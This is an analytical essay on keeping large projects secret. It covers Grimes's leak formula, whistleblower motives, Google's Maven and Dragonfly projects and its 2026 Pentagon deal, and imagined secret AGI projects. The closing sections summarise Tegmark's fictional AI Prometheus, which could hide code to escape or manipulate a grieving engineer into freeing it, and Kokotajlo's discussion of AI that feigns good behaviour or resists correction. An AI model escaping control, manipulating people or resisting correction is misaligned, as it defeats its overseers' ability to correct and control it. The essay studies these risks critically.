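Some people don't need to be frightened into keeping secrets, because it is their job. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison officer between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s, on professional secret-keepers. Hagen warns against judging them by the loose talk of political operatives. Such an officer may never ask whether the reason for a secret is a good one.

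These examples show that a project can function with staff who doubt its story. But a project that relies on pressure has to keep applying it. Vladimir Pasechnik defected once he was in Paris, where the KGB had much less power over him.

### A formula for leaks

Whether or not they believe the story, a project's leaders want to know how likely someone is to talk. The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a formula for this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). His aim was to show that certain popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, would require too many people to keep quiet. For a secret that the same number of people know throughout, the formula is:

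L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

L is the chance that an insider exposes the secret within t years. N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The expression exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross sets out the reasoning. One person stays quiet for a year with probability 1 − p, so N people all stay quiet with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one talks with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this last probability as the average number of leaks per year. A standard formula for rare, independent events then gives the chance of no leak in t years, and subtracting that from 1 gives L.

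Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. The first was PRISM, the National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third was misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory, which Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist there, exposed. For each, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and calculated p from that. PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, gave the lowest value, 4.09 in a million. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gave almost the same. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave 245 in a million, about 60 times the PRISM value.

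Grimes used the lowest value, to be generous to the conspirators. For 50 people over ten years, the chance that at least one talks in a given year is about 0.0002. Ten years of that gives 0.002, and the chance of exposure is 0.2%. For 5,000 people the yearly figure is about 0.02 and the chance over ten years is 18%. The value from the FBI case gives very different answers:

| People who know | Exposed within ten years, using p from PRISM | Exposed within ten years, using p from the FBI case |
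|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 500 | 2% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 18% | 99.9% |

The formula also shows how much a cover story can reduce the risk of a leak. Suppose the weather centre has 5,000 workers, and its leaders tell 50 of them the truth and the rest the weather story. If the 4,950 suspect nothing, N falls from 5,000 to 50 and the ten-year risk falls from 18% to 0.2%. To achieve this by persuasion alone, the leaders would have to make each of the 5,000 a hundred times less likely to talk. Grimes thinks secrets probably last because few people know them, rather than because those people are unusually discreet.

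In practice, uncleared workers notice things. If each of the 4,950 were a tenth as likely to expose the project as a cleared colleague, the ten-year risk would be 2.2%, and most of it would come from people who had never been told the secret. The weather story therefore has to be convincing enough to keep them from suspecting that there is one.

### Errors and guesses

The first version of the paper contained a mistake. Its graph of a secret whose keepers gradually die showed the chance that the secret had been exposed rising to 38% after 29 years and then falling. Robbins (2017) pointed out in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes's *Correction*, published in March 2016, replaced the faulty step with an integral, which adds up the risk as N changes. The formula for a constant N did not change, so the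 worked example still holds.

A smaller flaw remains, which matters only for huge groups. The formula uses the chance of a leak in a given year as the average number of leaks per year, so that average can't exceed 1. Even if everyone on Earth shared a secret, the formula would give them a 37% chance of keeping it for a year. Under this formula, a group of any size takes at least about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. This is why Grimes's estimates for a faked moon landing (411,000 people) and a suppressed cancer cure (714,000 people) are so close, at 3.7 and 3.2 years.

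The value of p is a much bigger problem, because it depends on guesses about how many people knew. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the agency's entire staff. Grimes admits that far fewer probably knew, and Robbins suggests hundreds or even tens. If the true number was 300, p would be a hundred times higher, and a secret shared by 50 people would have an 18% chance of coming out within ten years, the same as Grimes's figure for 5,000.

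Missing cases bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because Grimes could study only exposed secrets. Hagen argues that nobody can say how many others have stayed secret. Grimes accepts that this may make p too high, but thinks the generous head counts more than offset it. That may be so, but nobody can check it without a list of the secrets that were kept.

The three cases don't fit the formula very well either. Hagen draws on the philosopher M Dentith, who objects that none of the people who exposed the cases was a conspirator. Whitehurst had not taken part in the fraud, and Peter Buxtun, who exposed Tuskegee, was a worried health official. Researchers had even published the Tuskegee results in medical journals. Hagen concedes that all three whistleblowers worked inside the institutions they exposed, which partly answers the objection to Grimes's approach. But this suggests that N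 should include everyone in a position to find out, a number even harder to estimate than the number who officially know.

Grimes also assumes that one leak is enough to end a secret. Neither John Raper's newspaper article about Los Alamos nor Klaus Fuchs's reports to the Soviet Union ended the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Some secrets also need to last only a short time. The story about an exploding ammunition store in New Mexico was needed for only three weeks.

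Finally, the formula gives everyone the same chance of talking every year, regardless of what anyone else does. But Kuran's engineers stay silent together and then speak together. If real staff behave like them, ten quiet years are poor evidence that the eleventh will be quiet.

The formula is still useful for comparing a large secret with a small one, but, as Ross points out, it can't rule out a small one. Hagen suggests that a faked moon landing might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth. For 300 people, even Grimes's formula gives a 6% chance of exposure in fifty years. A better argument against the hoax, which Hagen mentions in a footnote, is that Soviet astronomers tracked the flight and had a strong motive to expose a fake.

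### Thirty people who talked

Grimes models talking as a matter of chance, with probability p. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines why people talk, using 30 whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020 drawn at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases came from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy, and usually involved organisations with more than 10,000 employees.

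At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had some hope of money, though few could have claimed an official reward. Because whistleblowers like to give noble reasons, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at what each person stood to gain. An earlier study of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry also found that integrity, justice and altruism were the main motives.

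The obstacles were mostly practical. The sources were often unclear about them, so Beri and Baker give ranges. Between 47% and 77% of the whistleblowers had to overcome social pressure, such as the prospect of losing their standing among colleagues. Between 43% and 83% feared retaliation, and 40% to 83% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Beri and Baker could identify only two people who were held back by concern about the effect on the organisation. The fear of retaliation was reasonable, since organisations retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases and four people received death threats.

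These results suggest that belief and fear prevent leaks in different ways. A convincing inside rationale gives people less moral reason to expose the project. Threats, good pay and loyalty to colleagues leave that reason in place but make it harder to act on. The study can't show which works better, because it includes only people who overcame the obstacles, and colleagues who had the same doubts but stayed silent are mostly missing. It also favours famous cases, which probably explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity.

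The timing of the reports fits poorly with Grimes's formula. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported what they knew within a year of discovering it. If that is typical, people are most likely to talk soon after they learn the truth, and a project that regularly clears new staff runs more risk than one that keeps the same staff for ten years.

Half of the 30 went first to someone inside their own organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Whitehurst had written hundreds of letters to his superiors, and Buxtun went to the press after managers did not take his worries seriously. Managers therefore have some influence over p, because an employee who gets a serious answer to an objection may never call a reporter.

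At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing. This would be expected if compartmentation works, since people who see only a fragment have little to report. But it would also be true of almost any list of successful whistleblowers, because reporters and investigators tend to ignore fragments.

### Who has to believe what

Belief can help a concealed project to persuade outsiders, recruit staff and prevent leaks. These jobs require different people to believe different things.

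A cover story is more likely to persuade outsiders if the people who speak to them believe it, but nobody else has to. The Munich experiment suggests that sincerity makes these speakers slightly more persuasive in person. It helps less in a written statement, and not at all once an opponent has evidence that the story is false, as Khrushchev did in May 1960.

Recruiting depends on the inside rationale, which a newcomer hears while refusing is still fairly easy. The newcomer doesn't have to believe all of it, and Alibek did not. Once someone has signed a secrecy agreement, moved house and won a promotion, they have other reasons to stay, and the rationale matters less. Nobody has tested this as carefully as Schwardmann and van der Weele tested persuasion, so the evidence comes mostly from people's memories of why they joined.

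Preventing leaks requires a more lasting belief, because cleared staff must keep believing that the secrecy is justified after they learn the facts. Believing in the work is not enough. Fuchs was willing to help build the atomic bomb but did not accept that it should be kept from the Soviet Union. Uncleared staff need no view on the secrecy if the cover story satisfies them. A project with 50 frightened doubters may therefore keep its secret longer than one with 5,000 believers, any of whom could change their minds.

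## Google's drone contract and its censored search engine, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Google's managers were running two projects that they hid from most of the company's employees. Project Maven was a contract to help the Pentagon find objects in video from military drones, and Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China. Reporters exposed both in 2018, and employee protests helped end them. Google's managers could fire people who talked, but they had far less power over their staff than the KGB had over Soviet scientists.

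### A contract in another company's name

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron published the first report on Google's part in the project, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. They wrote that Maven's software had to recognise vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories and also let the military track people as they came and went.

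Google had joined by September 2017, but only as a subcontractor. The Pentagon's contract was with ECS Federal, which made Google's role hard for outsiders to find. *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), a report by the American investigative news site The Intercept, later published some of Google's internal emails about the deal. In one, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team told colleagues that neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent, and that the Pentagon would say nothing about Google without the company's approval.

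Other emails were about what to say if Google announced the deal. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google's cloud business, called it "red meat to the media". She and Diane Greene, who ran the business, had been promoting what they called humanistic AI, and Li wanted to protect that image. According to the *New York Times*, Li suggested presenting the deal as ordinary cloud computing and avoiding any mention of AI at all costs. The work did use Google's cloud, but that description would have left out the AI, which people were likely to object to.

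Black warned that the news would get out anyway and asked whether it would be better to release it "on our terms", but Google announced nothing.

### "Non-offensive uses only"

Google's work on Maven stayed secret for about six months. Early in 2018 someone shared information about it on an internal mailing list, and Conger and Cameron published their report the following week. Google told them it was running a pilot project to give the Pentagon open-source software for recognising objects in unclassified data. The company said the software flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

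The first part of this reply was true but incomplete. Anyone could download the software, TensorFlow, so a reader might have concluded that Google was offering little more than technical support. An internal timeline that The Intercept obtained describes a larger effort. In October 2017 the general in charge of Maven met 50 members of Google's team, and a week later some of them visited an air base to meet the analysts who would use their product. Google's engineers kept improving the product with the military and were considering harder tasks that their customers had raised.

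The claim that the uses were non-offensive is harder to judge. Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* says that Maven was supposed to help analysts narrow their focus on potential targets. Conger and Cameron reported that the military had been using Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017. That use may not have included Google's part, because the timeline had Air Force analysts starting to test that part in June 2018. Google accurately described what the software did but omitted what the military might do with the results.

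Greene also told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. According to Black's email, Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, and spending would grow to a budgeted $250 million a year. The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's expected revenue, although Black may have meant the Pentagon's spending on the whole programme. Greene may have been quoting the value of the signed contract, so the emails do not prove her number false. But her sales team thought Maven was "directly related" to a cloud contract worth billions of dollars. Employees deciding whether to object would have wanted to know that, so her answer was at best incomplete.

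About 4,000 people, roughly 4% of the workforce according to Fortune (2021), signed a petition against the contract, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 executives told staff that Google would not renew it. The Intercept (2018) reported that the work would continue until March 2019 and that the executives had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. When the contract ended, Google's legal chief, Kent Walker, told staff that the company's ethics reviewers had approved another technology vendor for Maven, according to The Intercept (2019).

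### A secret from colleagues

Google had run a censored search service in China from 2006 to 2010, when it withdrew over censorship and hacking. Sergey Brin, a co-founder who was born in the Soviet Union, had argued for leaving. In 2016 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a few other executives began to discuss going back, and engineers started work on Dragonfly early in 2017. The Intercept, which exposed the project in August 2018, reported that the app would remove banned websites from its results, show no results for blacklisted phrases, and link each person's searches to their phone number.

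Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about Dragonfly, the censored search engine. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) describes how managers kept the number down. Leaders often discussed the project only in person and took no notes at high-level meetings. They told some people working on it that they could lose their jobs for mentioning it to other colleagues. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, discouraged teams from communicating with one another except through his own team. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had been at Google for 14 years, said that people on even its most confidential projects could normally talk openly to one another.

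The main purpose of this compartmentation was to keep Dragonfly secret from Google's own staff. One employee said the leaders' biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow them down. Another said Beaumont would have preferred that most people learn of Dragonfly on the day it launched. Because Google needed the Chinese government's approval, it had already shown officials several prototypes, and they knew more about the project than almost anyone at Google.

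Google did not need a cover story for Dragonfly, its censored search engine, before the leak, because a few hundred programmers working in its usual offices gave outsiders no reason to ask questions.

### What the Dragonfly team heard

On 18 July 2018 Ben Gomes, Google's head of search, gave the people working on the censored search engine a reason to do the work. The Intercept published his speech in *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google’s Official Story on China* (2018). He said that China was the biggest opportunity to serve more people, and that "if you take our mission seriously, that's where our key focus should be". He also said that they would learn from Chinese innovations, and assured them that the company was trying to protect their careers.

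Gomes was probably sincere about the mission, but it only partly explained the project. The transcript contains no mention of the censorship his listeners were building into the app or of the money Google might earn in a country with more than 750 million internet users.

Beaumont gave them another reason. According to three people on the project, he said that Brin had met senior Chinese officials and told them he wanted to return, obeying local laws as necessary. This was reassuring because Brin was known for opposing censorship. But the teams were not allowed to discuss it with Brin or other senior leaders, so they could not check what Beaumont had said. In August Brin told employees he had not known about Dragonfly until the press reported it, and two of the sources suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented him. Both accounts could be true, since Brin might have talked about returning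 to China without knowing that anyone had started work on it.

### Keeping out the reviewers

Google's legal, privacy and security staff normally review every new product. In January 2017 Zunger was assigned Dragonfly's privacy review, which he worked on with a group of six to eight people. He says Beaumont wanted the review to be a formality. When Beaumont heard that the reviewers planned to ask whether hackers could break into the system and whether users would control their own data, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

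Their report warned that Google would become part of the Chinese state's system of policing and surveillance and would have little power to refuse official requests or warn its users. Zunger expected to present it to Pichai. The meeting took place in late June 2017, after several postponements, but nobody told Zunger or the security staff. He was already leaving for another job, and said he would probably have resigned in protest otherwise.

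Caesar Sengupta, a Google executive, replied on Twitter that there had been "no sidelining of privacy and security". Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, points out that Sengupta said he had worked on Dragonfly but not that he had helped lead it. Three other people on the project supported Zunger's account, so Sengupta's denial is probably false, although nobody has published the records that would settle it.

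The managers' decision to avoid the reviewers damaged the project. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory whose search box sent people to Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Dragonfly's engineers collected the searches people typed there and used them to work out which results the Chinese authorities would block. According to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018), the privacy team should have reviewed this but learned of it only from the news that August. After the team confronted the managers, Google told the engineers to stop using the data. The engineers then had to work with searches by Chinese speakers in countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which were too different to be much use. By December several groups had moved to projects for other countries, and work on Dragonfly had effectively ended.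 A Google vice-president told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had terminated the project.

### "Some exploration"

For two weeks after the leak, Google told reporters only that it would not discuss "speculation about future plans". Pichai then spoke at a staff meeting, which The Intercept's *Google Executives Misled Staff in Meeting on China Censorship* (2018) describes. Over the next four months he and two other executives gave similar accounts to the press and Congress:

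| Speaker and audience | Statement | What other evidence shows | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai to staff, August | Dragonfly was "in an exploration stage" | In July, managers had told the team to have it ready to launch | False |
| Pichai to staff, August, and Keith Enright to the Senate, September | Google was not close to launching | Gomes had hoped for six to nine months, but Beijing had not approved it | Partial |
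| Gomes to the BBC, September | Google had done only "some exploration" and had no plans to launch | He had discussed the launch with the team two months earlier | False |
| Pichai to Congress, December | Google had no plans "right now" to launch | The engineers had lost their main data and some had moved to other work | True |

When the transcript of Gomes's speech came out, a Google spokeswoman told the BBC that his comments matched the state of the project and that anyone who suggested otherwise was "simply wrong" (Lee, *Leak chips away at Google's secrecy on China*). Her claim has some merit. Gomes had told the team that their project had "no obvious outcome" and that nobody should be too definite about the timing, and the leak itself may have changed the plans. But the uncertainty was mostly about when Beijing would agree, and exploration is a poor description of a project on which about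 300 people had worked, most of them full-time.

Enright, Google's chief privacy officer, told the senators that he was "not clear on the contours" of Dragonfly. He may have been sincere, since managers had kept parts of the project from the privacy staff. No public evidence shows how much he knew.

Some employees tried to correct the official account by posting a memo about Dragonfly on an internal list for ethical concerns. Google removed the memo, and its human resources department contacted people who had opened or saved it, according to Packt Hub's *While we are saying it’s going to be six and nine months*.

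### Why the staff objected

Unlike workers at Oak Ridge, who had no way to look up whether what a supervisor said was true, Google's engineers could search much of the company's code and many of its internal documents, and share what they found on mailing lists. Managers could restrict the files of one project, as they did with Dragonfly for more than 18 months. But once employees knew what to look for, some of them could check the claims of any executive who played the project down.

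Google had also hired many people who were likely to object. Its stated mission was to make the world's information "universally accessible and useful", and its informal motto was "don't be evil". An engineer who had joined for those reasons could see a censored search engine as a betrayal. Gomes also appealed to the mission, but he emphasized reaching more users, while critics cared more about what those users could read. The person who first told The Intercept about Dragonfly objected to companies and governments "collaborating in the oppression of their people", a moral motive like those of most whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study.

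### The weapons pledge

Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract* reports that Google published its AI principles on 7 June 2018, less than a week after deciding not to renew its Maven contract. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, quotes the section "Applications we will not pursue", which ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Another clause ruled out technology whose purpose contravened human rights. The Intercept asked how Dragonfly fitted with that clause and got no answer.

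Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, says the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in 2018. But they did not rule out other military work.

In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. In a post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a co-author cited global competition for AI leadership, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. He had acknowledged a moment earlier that the company had "updated things recently", so he was not hiding the revision. But his description of the principles was false, because the 2018 text had also named things that Google would not do whatever the benefits, and those promises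 were gone.

### The letter of April 2026

By 2026 Google shared a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and was supplying Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon now wanted to use AI companies' models on its classified networks for any lawful purpose.

In February Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, officially because of a lack of "resourcing". According to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes, the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's explanation was a partial rationale if the company really was short of staff or money; otherwise it was a small cover story, unusual because it hid the company's ethical concerns from a customer.

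Turner spent that spring trying to prevent a classified deal. He writes that senior managers kept telling him Google would not agree to such broad terms, though he names none of them and admits that readers can't verify his account of these private conversations. On 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse the deal, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote, "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

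The next day several sources confirmed that Google had signed. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon could use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and legal experts said the restrictions were unenforceable.

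Google did not announce the deal to its employees. Turner heard about it at 11:45 p.m. from a group on the messaging app Signal. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal memo said Google "proudly" worked with the military. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement and that many colleagues still did not know about it.

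Managers also reassured staff that the military would only get "API access" to commercial models. With API access, customers usually send requests to the developer's computers, where the developer can check them for misuse. Turner suspects that Gemini instead runs on isolated military servers that Google can't monitor. That is a guess, but classified systems normally have to be separate from commercial ones. If he is right, the reassurance was true but misleading.

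### After the letter

The letter gathered about a thousand signatures, a quarter as many as the Maven petition, and Google kept the contract. The company had less reason to fear exposure than in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so employees who left in protest had fewer places to go. Google had also made it harder for staff to organise. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company afterwards closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She added that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and that companies hoped to replace engineers with AI. Workers would lose more bargaining power if automated research needs fewer people, as some forecasters expect.

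Turner resigned, as did René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security. In October, Andreas Kirsch, a Google DeepMind researcher, also resigned and said that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deployed its AI.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left the same month. She had joined what she considered "a dream company" in 2023, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), and had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she said she had come to see this work as "building the nice face of the devil". There is no evidence that Google set up its electricity research to hide anything, unlike General Electric's monkey capsules, which had existed to hide a spy satellite. Liguori complained that her team talked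 about its good projects and never mentioned Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. The Pentagon deal in April made her decide to leave.

Google told the BBC that it reviewed all its government contracts under its AI principles and that employees could raise concerns safely, according to *I Am Ashamed of My Work* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews. Liguori said people were afraid of retaliation. She had signed an agreement with a clause barring her from criticising Google for life, but she spoke to reporters anyway. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that DeepMind staff were by then protesting that the clause could silence warnings about AI risks. In early November a Google executive told British employees that Google would not enforce the clause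 against people who criticised the company after leaving.

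## Imagined secret AI projects and the case against them, 2014 to 2025

Google's managers hid Dragonfly from colleagues who were likely to object. The leaders of two fictional secret AI projects don't face such opposition. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's stories about a world called dath ilan, people who don't know the reason for the secrecy trust those who do. In the prologue to Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, everyone on the project knows the truth and supports the plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that a real secret AI project would probably end in catastrophe even if nobody inside it leaked the secret.

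### The people who pretend to retire

Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, introduced dath ilan, an imaginary, better-organised Earth, in an April Fools' Day post in 2014. In the post, he pretended to be an ordinary man from that world who had invented none of his own ideas. He later revised the setting in online stories, some of them co-written. In the revised version, according to Alignment Forum's *dath ilan*, a billion people live under one world government. The Keepers, a group trained much more rigorously in reasoning than anyone else, act as a counterweight to it.

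A few generations before the stories take place, the highest Keeper secretly tells nine senior legislators about a danger that includes AGI. They then call an emergency closed session of the 324 elected representatives. The Keeper asks the representatives to slow or stop several major technologies and to allow far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered. Roughly a fifth of the world's smart people, present and future, are to pretend to burn out or retire, then work on a secret project.

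She tells the representatives only that the universe has turned out to be more dangerous than people had hoped. She could explain the reasoning, but that would add to the risk because nobody has yet set up a way to stop the information from spreading. The result is an unusual division of knowledge:

| Group | What they hear | Why they might accept it |
|---|---|---|
| The Keepers and nine legislators | The danger and the plan | They can examine the reasoning |
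| The 324 representatives | The plan, but not the reasoning | The nine legislators stand beside the Keeper and support her |
| The people who "retire" | What the secret project is for | They can study the problem themselves |
| Everyone else | That some able colleagues have burned out | Burnout is ordinary, and they expect the Keepers to have secrets |

The public also helps the project without knowing it. Through lessons about imaginary aliens and badly run economies, schools teach children some of the main ideas in AI safety, such as that a very intelligent being could want almost anything, and that pushing hard to raise a score tends to produce a high score but little of what it was supposed to measure. The narrator of the 2014 post suspects that officials also publicised the mathematics of agents that can modify themselves, so that as many people as possible would check the theory their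 AI developers were using. Unlike General Electric's life-support engineers, who unknowingly built a decoy for a spy satellite, the mathematicians who check this theory are helping with the secret project's real work.

These lessons have partial rationales. The mathematics is sound and the puzzles about aliens are worth solving, so a pupil who asks why the lessons matter can get a true answer that leaves out AI.

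### Trusting the Keepers

The government of dath ilan relies on prediction markets, where people bet on what a policy would lead to. The Keepers can bet too, and the government rarely adopts a policy they bet against. In one story, a character recalls that the Keepers opposed teaching children more computer science and explained only that "people will later vote that was a bad idea". The character doesn't know what they feared but believes them, and also admits that corrupt Keepers could steer the whole civilisation this way.

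The weak point of the arrangement is that people who have never heard of AGI can't judge whether the Keepers are handling it well. They have some protection against bad rulers, and *Dath Ilan*, by Yudkowsky and Ravid, lists an annual festival at which everyone rehearses overthrowing the government. But citizens would not know if the Keepers' handling of AGI called for a real overthrow.

Yudkowsky thinks dath ilan would succeed. Its markets give a 97% chance that people frozen at death will eventually live again, and he has confirmed that this implies at least as high a chance of solving alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. One reader objected that most of the people betting know nothing about AGI, so the price amounts to a press statement from the Keepers. The objection seems right, because a market price is informative when it combines what many people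 know, and here one group holds nearly all the relevant knowledge and has a secret to protect.

The size of the project is even harder to believe. Even if "smart people" means only the top one in a thousand, a fifth of them would be 200,000 people. Grimes's formula, with the low leak rate he took from PRISM, gives a 99.6% chance that one of them would expose the project within ten years. For the secret to have an even chance of lasting fifty years, each person would have to be about sixty times less likely to talk than Grimes assumed for the National Security Agency's staff.

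Yudkowsky's explanation is partly cultural. People in dath ilan grow up believing that some knowledge harms those who learn it, and that decent people don't pass it on. Dath ilan also has only one government, so there is no rival power to spy for and nowhere to defect to. By contrast, Vladimir Pasechnik could leave the Soviet weapons programme because he had a trip to Paris and the British government was willing to take him.

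### What happens to people who guess

In *dark ilan*, a comic story set in Yudkowsky's world, Ozy Brennan considers what such a society would do with people who work out the secret. A cheese inspector named Vellam deduces that AGI is possible, says nothing for two years, then reports himself because he is bored with cheese and goes to live in the hidden laboratory. One in ten of the people there also guessed the secret on their own. The CIA treated John Hollett in much the same way when his search for mining customers came too close to the Glomar Explorer's real mission.

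Vellam then notices that the official reason for hiding the world's history doesn't make sense. The Keepers claim that old books would show how quickly computers improve, but concealing that would require hiding only a century or two of history, and they have hidden all of it. Keepers in the story swear never to lie, though they may mislead with accurate statements, so when Vellam raises this with a Keeper, he listens for what she avoids denying. The secret of AGI turns out to be partly a test of character, which the Keepers use to find people who can handle a much stranger secret.

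Brennan's plot is a joke and not part of Yudkowsky's own account, but it illustrates a real weakness. Cleared staff who have learned one secret may stop looking for other explanations. The Soviet scientists who were told in confidence that their work was defensive had been given a second cover story.

### The Omega Team

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Life 3.0* in 2017. Its prologue is about the Omega Team, a group inside a larger AI company. Their colleagues think of them as dreamers whose goal is always decades away, and the team encourages this impression. This cover story takes little effort and is effective because people rarely investigate a group they expect to fail.

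The chief executive has picked the team for idealism as well as talent. He warns them that governments would do almost anything to shut them down or steal their code. They accept the risk because, like many physicists who joined the Manhattan Project, they think somebody worse will build the AI if they don't.

The team's AI, Prometheus, is especially good at designing AI, so it soon produces much better versions of itself. The team first earns money by having Prometheus work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where customers pay people for short online tasks. Prometheus then makes animated films, which the team sells through a media company. The team considers making computer games but worries that Prometheus could hide code in a game and escape. Later a network of companies sells Prometheus's inventions as the work of human engineers, and its news channels win the public's trust. The team eventually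 gains control of the world.

The story requires every team member to believe in both the work and the secrecy for as long as the plan lasts. The wartime physicists are a poor precedent for this, because Klaus Fuchs believed in the work but passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Later in the book, Tegmark imagines a different danger, in which Prometheus imitates the dead wife of a grieving team member, who then helps it escape.

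The number of people who have to keep the secret is much more plausible here than in dath ilan. Prometheus does work that would otherwise need thousands of employees, so very few people have to know. Using an AI also makes secrecy easier if it does what its developers want, though if it doesn't, they have a worse problem than a leak. Unlike an employee, it can't resign or meet a reporter, and its developers can read everything it writes and erase its memory.

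The hardest part of Tegmark's story to believe is that the project escapes detection. The team's products have to be good enough to take over one market after another without making rivals ask how a new company became so good so quickly. Prometheus can plan for suspicion, but journalists, tax inspectors and competitors would all have reasons to investigate. Dath ilan avoids this difficulty because the public sees no sudden progress that needs explaining. Computers there don't improve, and people who have never seen faster ones don't miss them.

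### Why real leaders would keep quiet

Kokotajlo's essay starts with an ordinary AI company that has just built AGI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he leads, published it in April 2025, after he had kept it in draft for about a year. He thought there was a good chance a company would train AGI before 2030.

He guessed, without giving data, that companies already waited three to nine months to announce a new capability, and he expected the company to keep quiet at first out of the same habit. He then argued that fear of the public, rivals and regulators would make the leaders of an AGI project want a longer delay, during which they could use the system to automate their research and build stronger systems.

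AGI would also make the secret easier to keep. Kokotajlo pointed out that a company whose AI does the research needs fewer people than Google needed for Maven or Dragonfly. He conceded that he might be wrong about this if training AGI required, for example, learning from millions of conversations with customers, since a company can't easily hide a system that it has to show to millions of people.

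### A few dozen people to check it

If only a few teams know about the system, Kokotajlo expects that only a few dozen people will be responsible for finding out whether it can be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and a few executive branch officials will read the reports and decide which worries to take seriously. They will hesitate to ask outside experts because each one could leak the secret.

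He lists some of the questions they would face, such as whether the AI should always obey its owners or expose them if they become corrupt, and whether an AI that behaves well is only pretending. They might also have to decide whether to adopt a redesign that would let people monitor the AI's thoughts but would be expensive and make it less capable. A small group under pressure to finish could easily talk itself out of that redesign.

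Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first test would set fire to the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe. He expects similar arguments inside an AGI project, with less calculation and more speculation, because nobody can yet predict scientifically what goals a given kind of training will produce. He notes that new SpaceX rockets have exploded even though the company understands its rockets far better than anyone understands large AI models.

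Kokotajlo distinguishes failures that leave an AI easy to correct from failures that lead it to hide the problem or resist correction. A rocket company can learn from an explosion, but he thinks one failure of the second kind could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its makers. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AI that its makers believe is aligned. A footnote gives percentages for the possible outcomes, but it has seven numbers for six outcomes and they add up to 95%, so they are evidence of little more than his pessimism.

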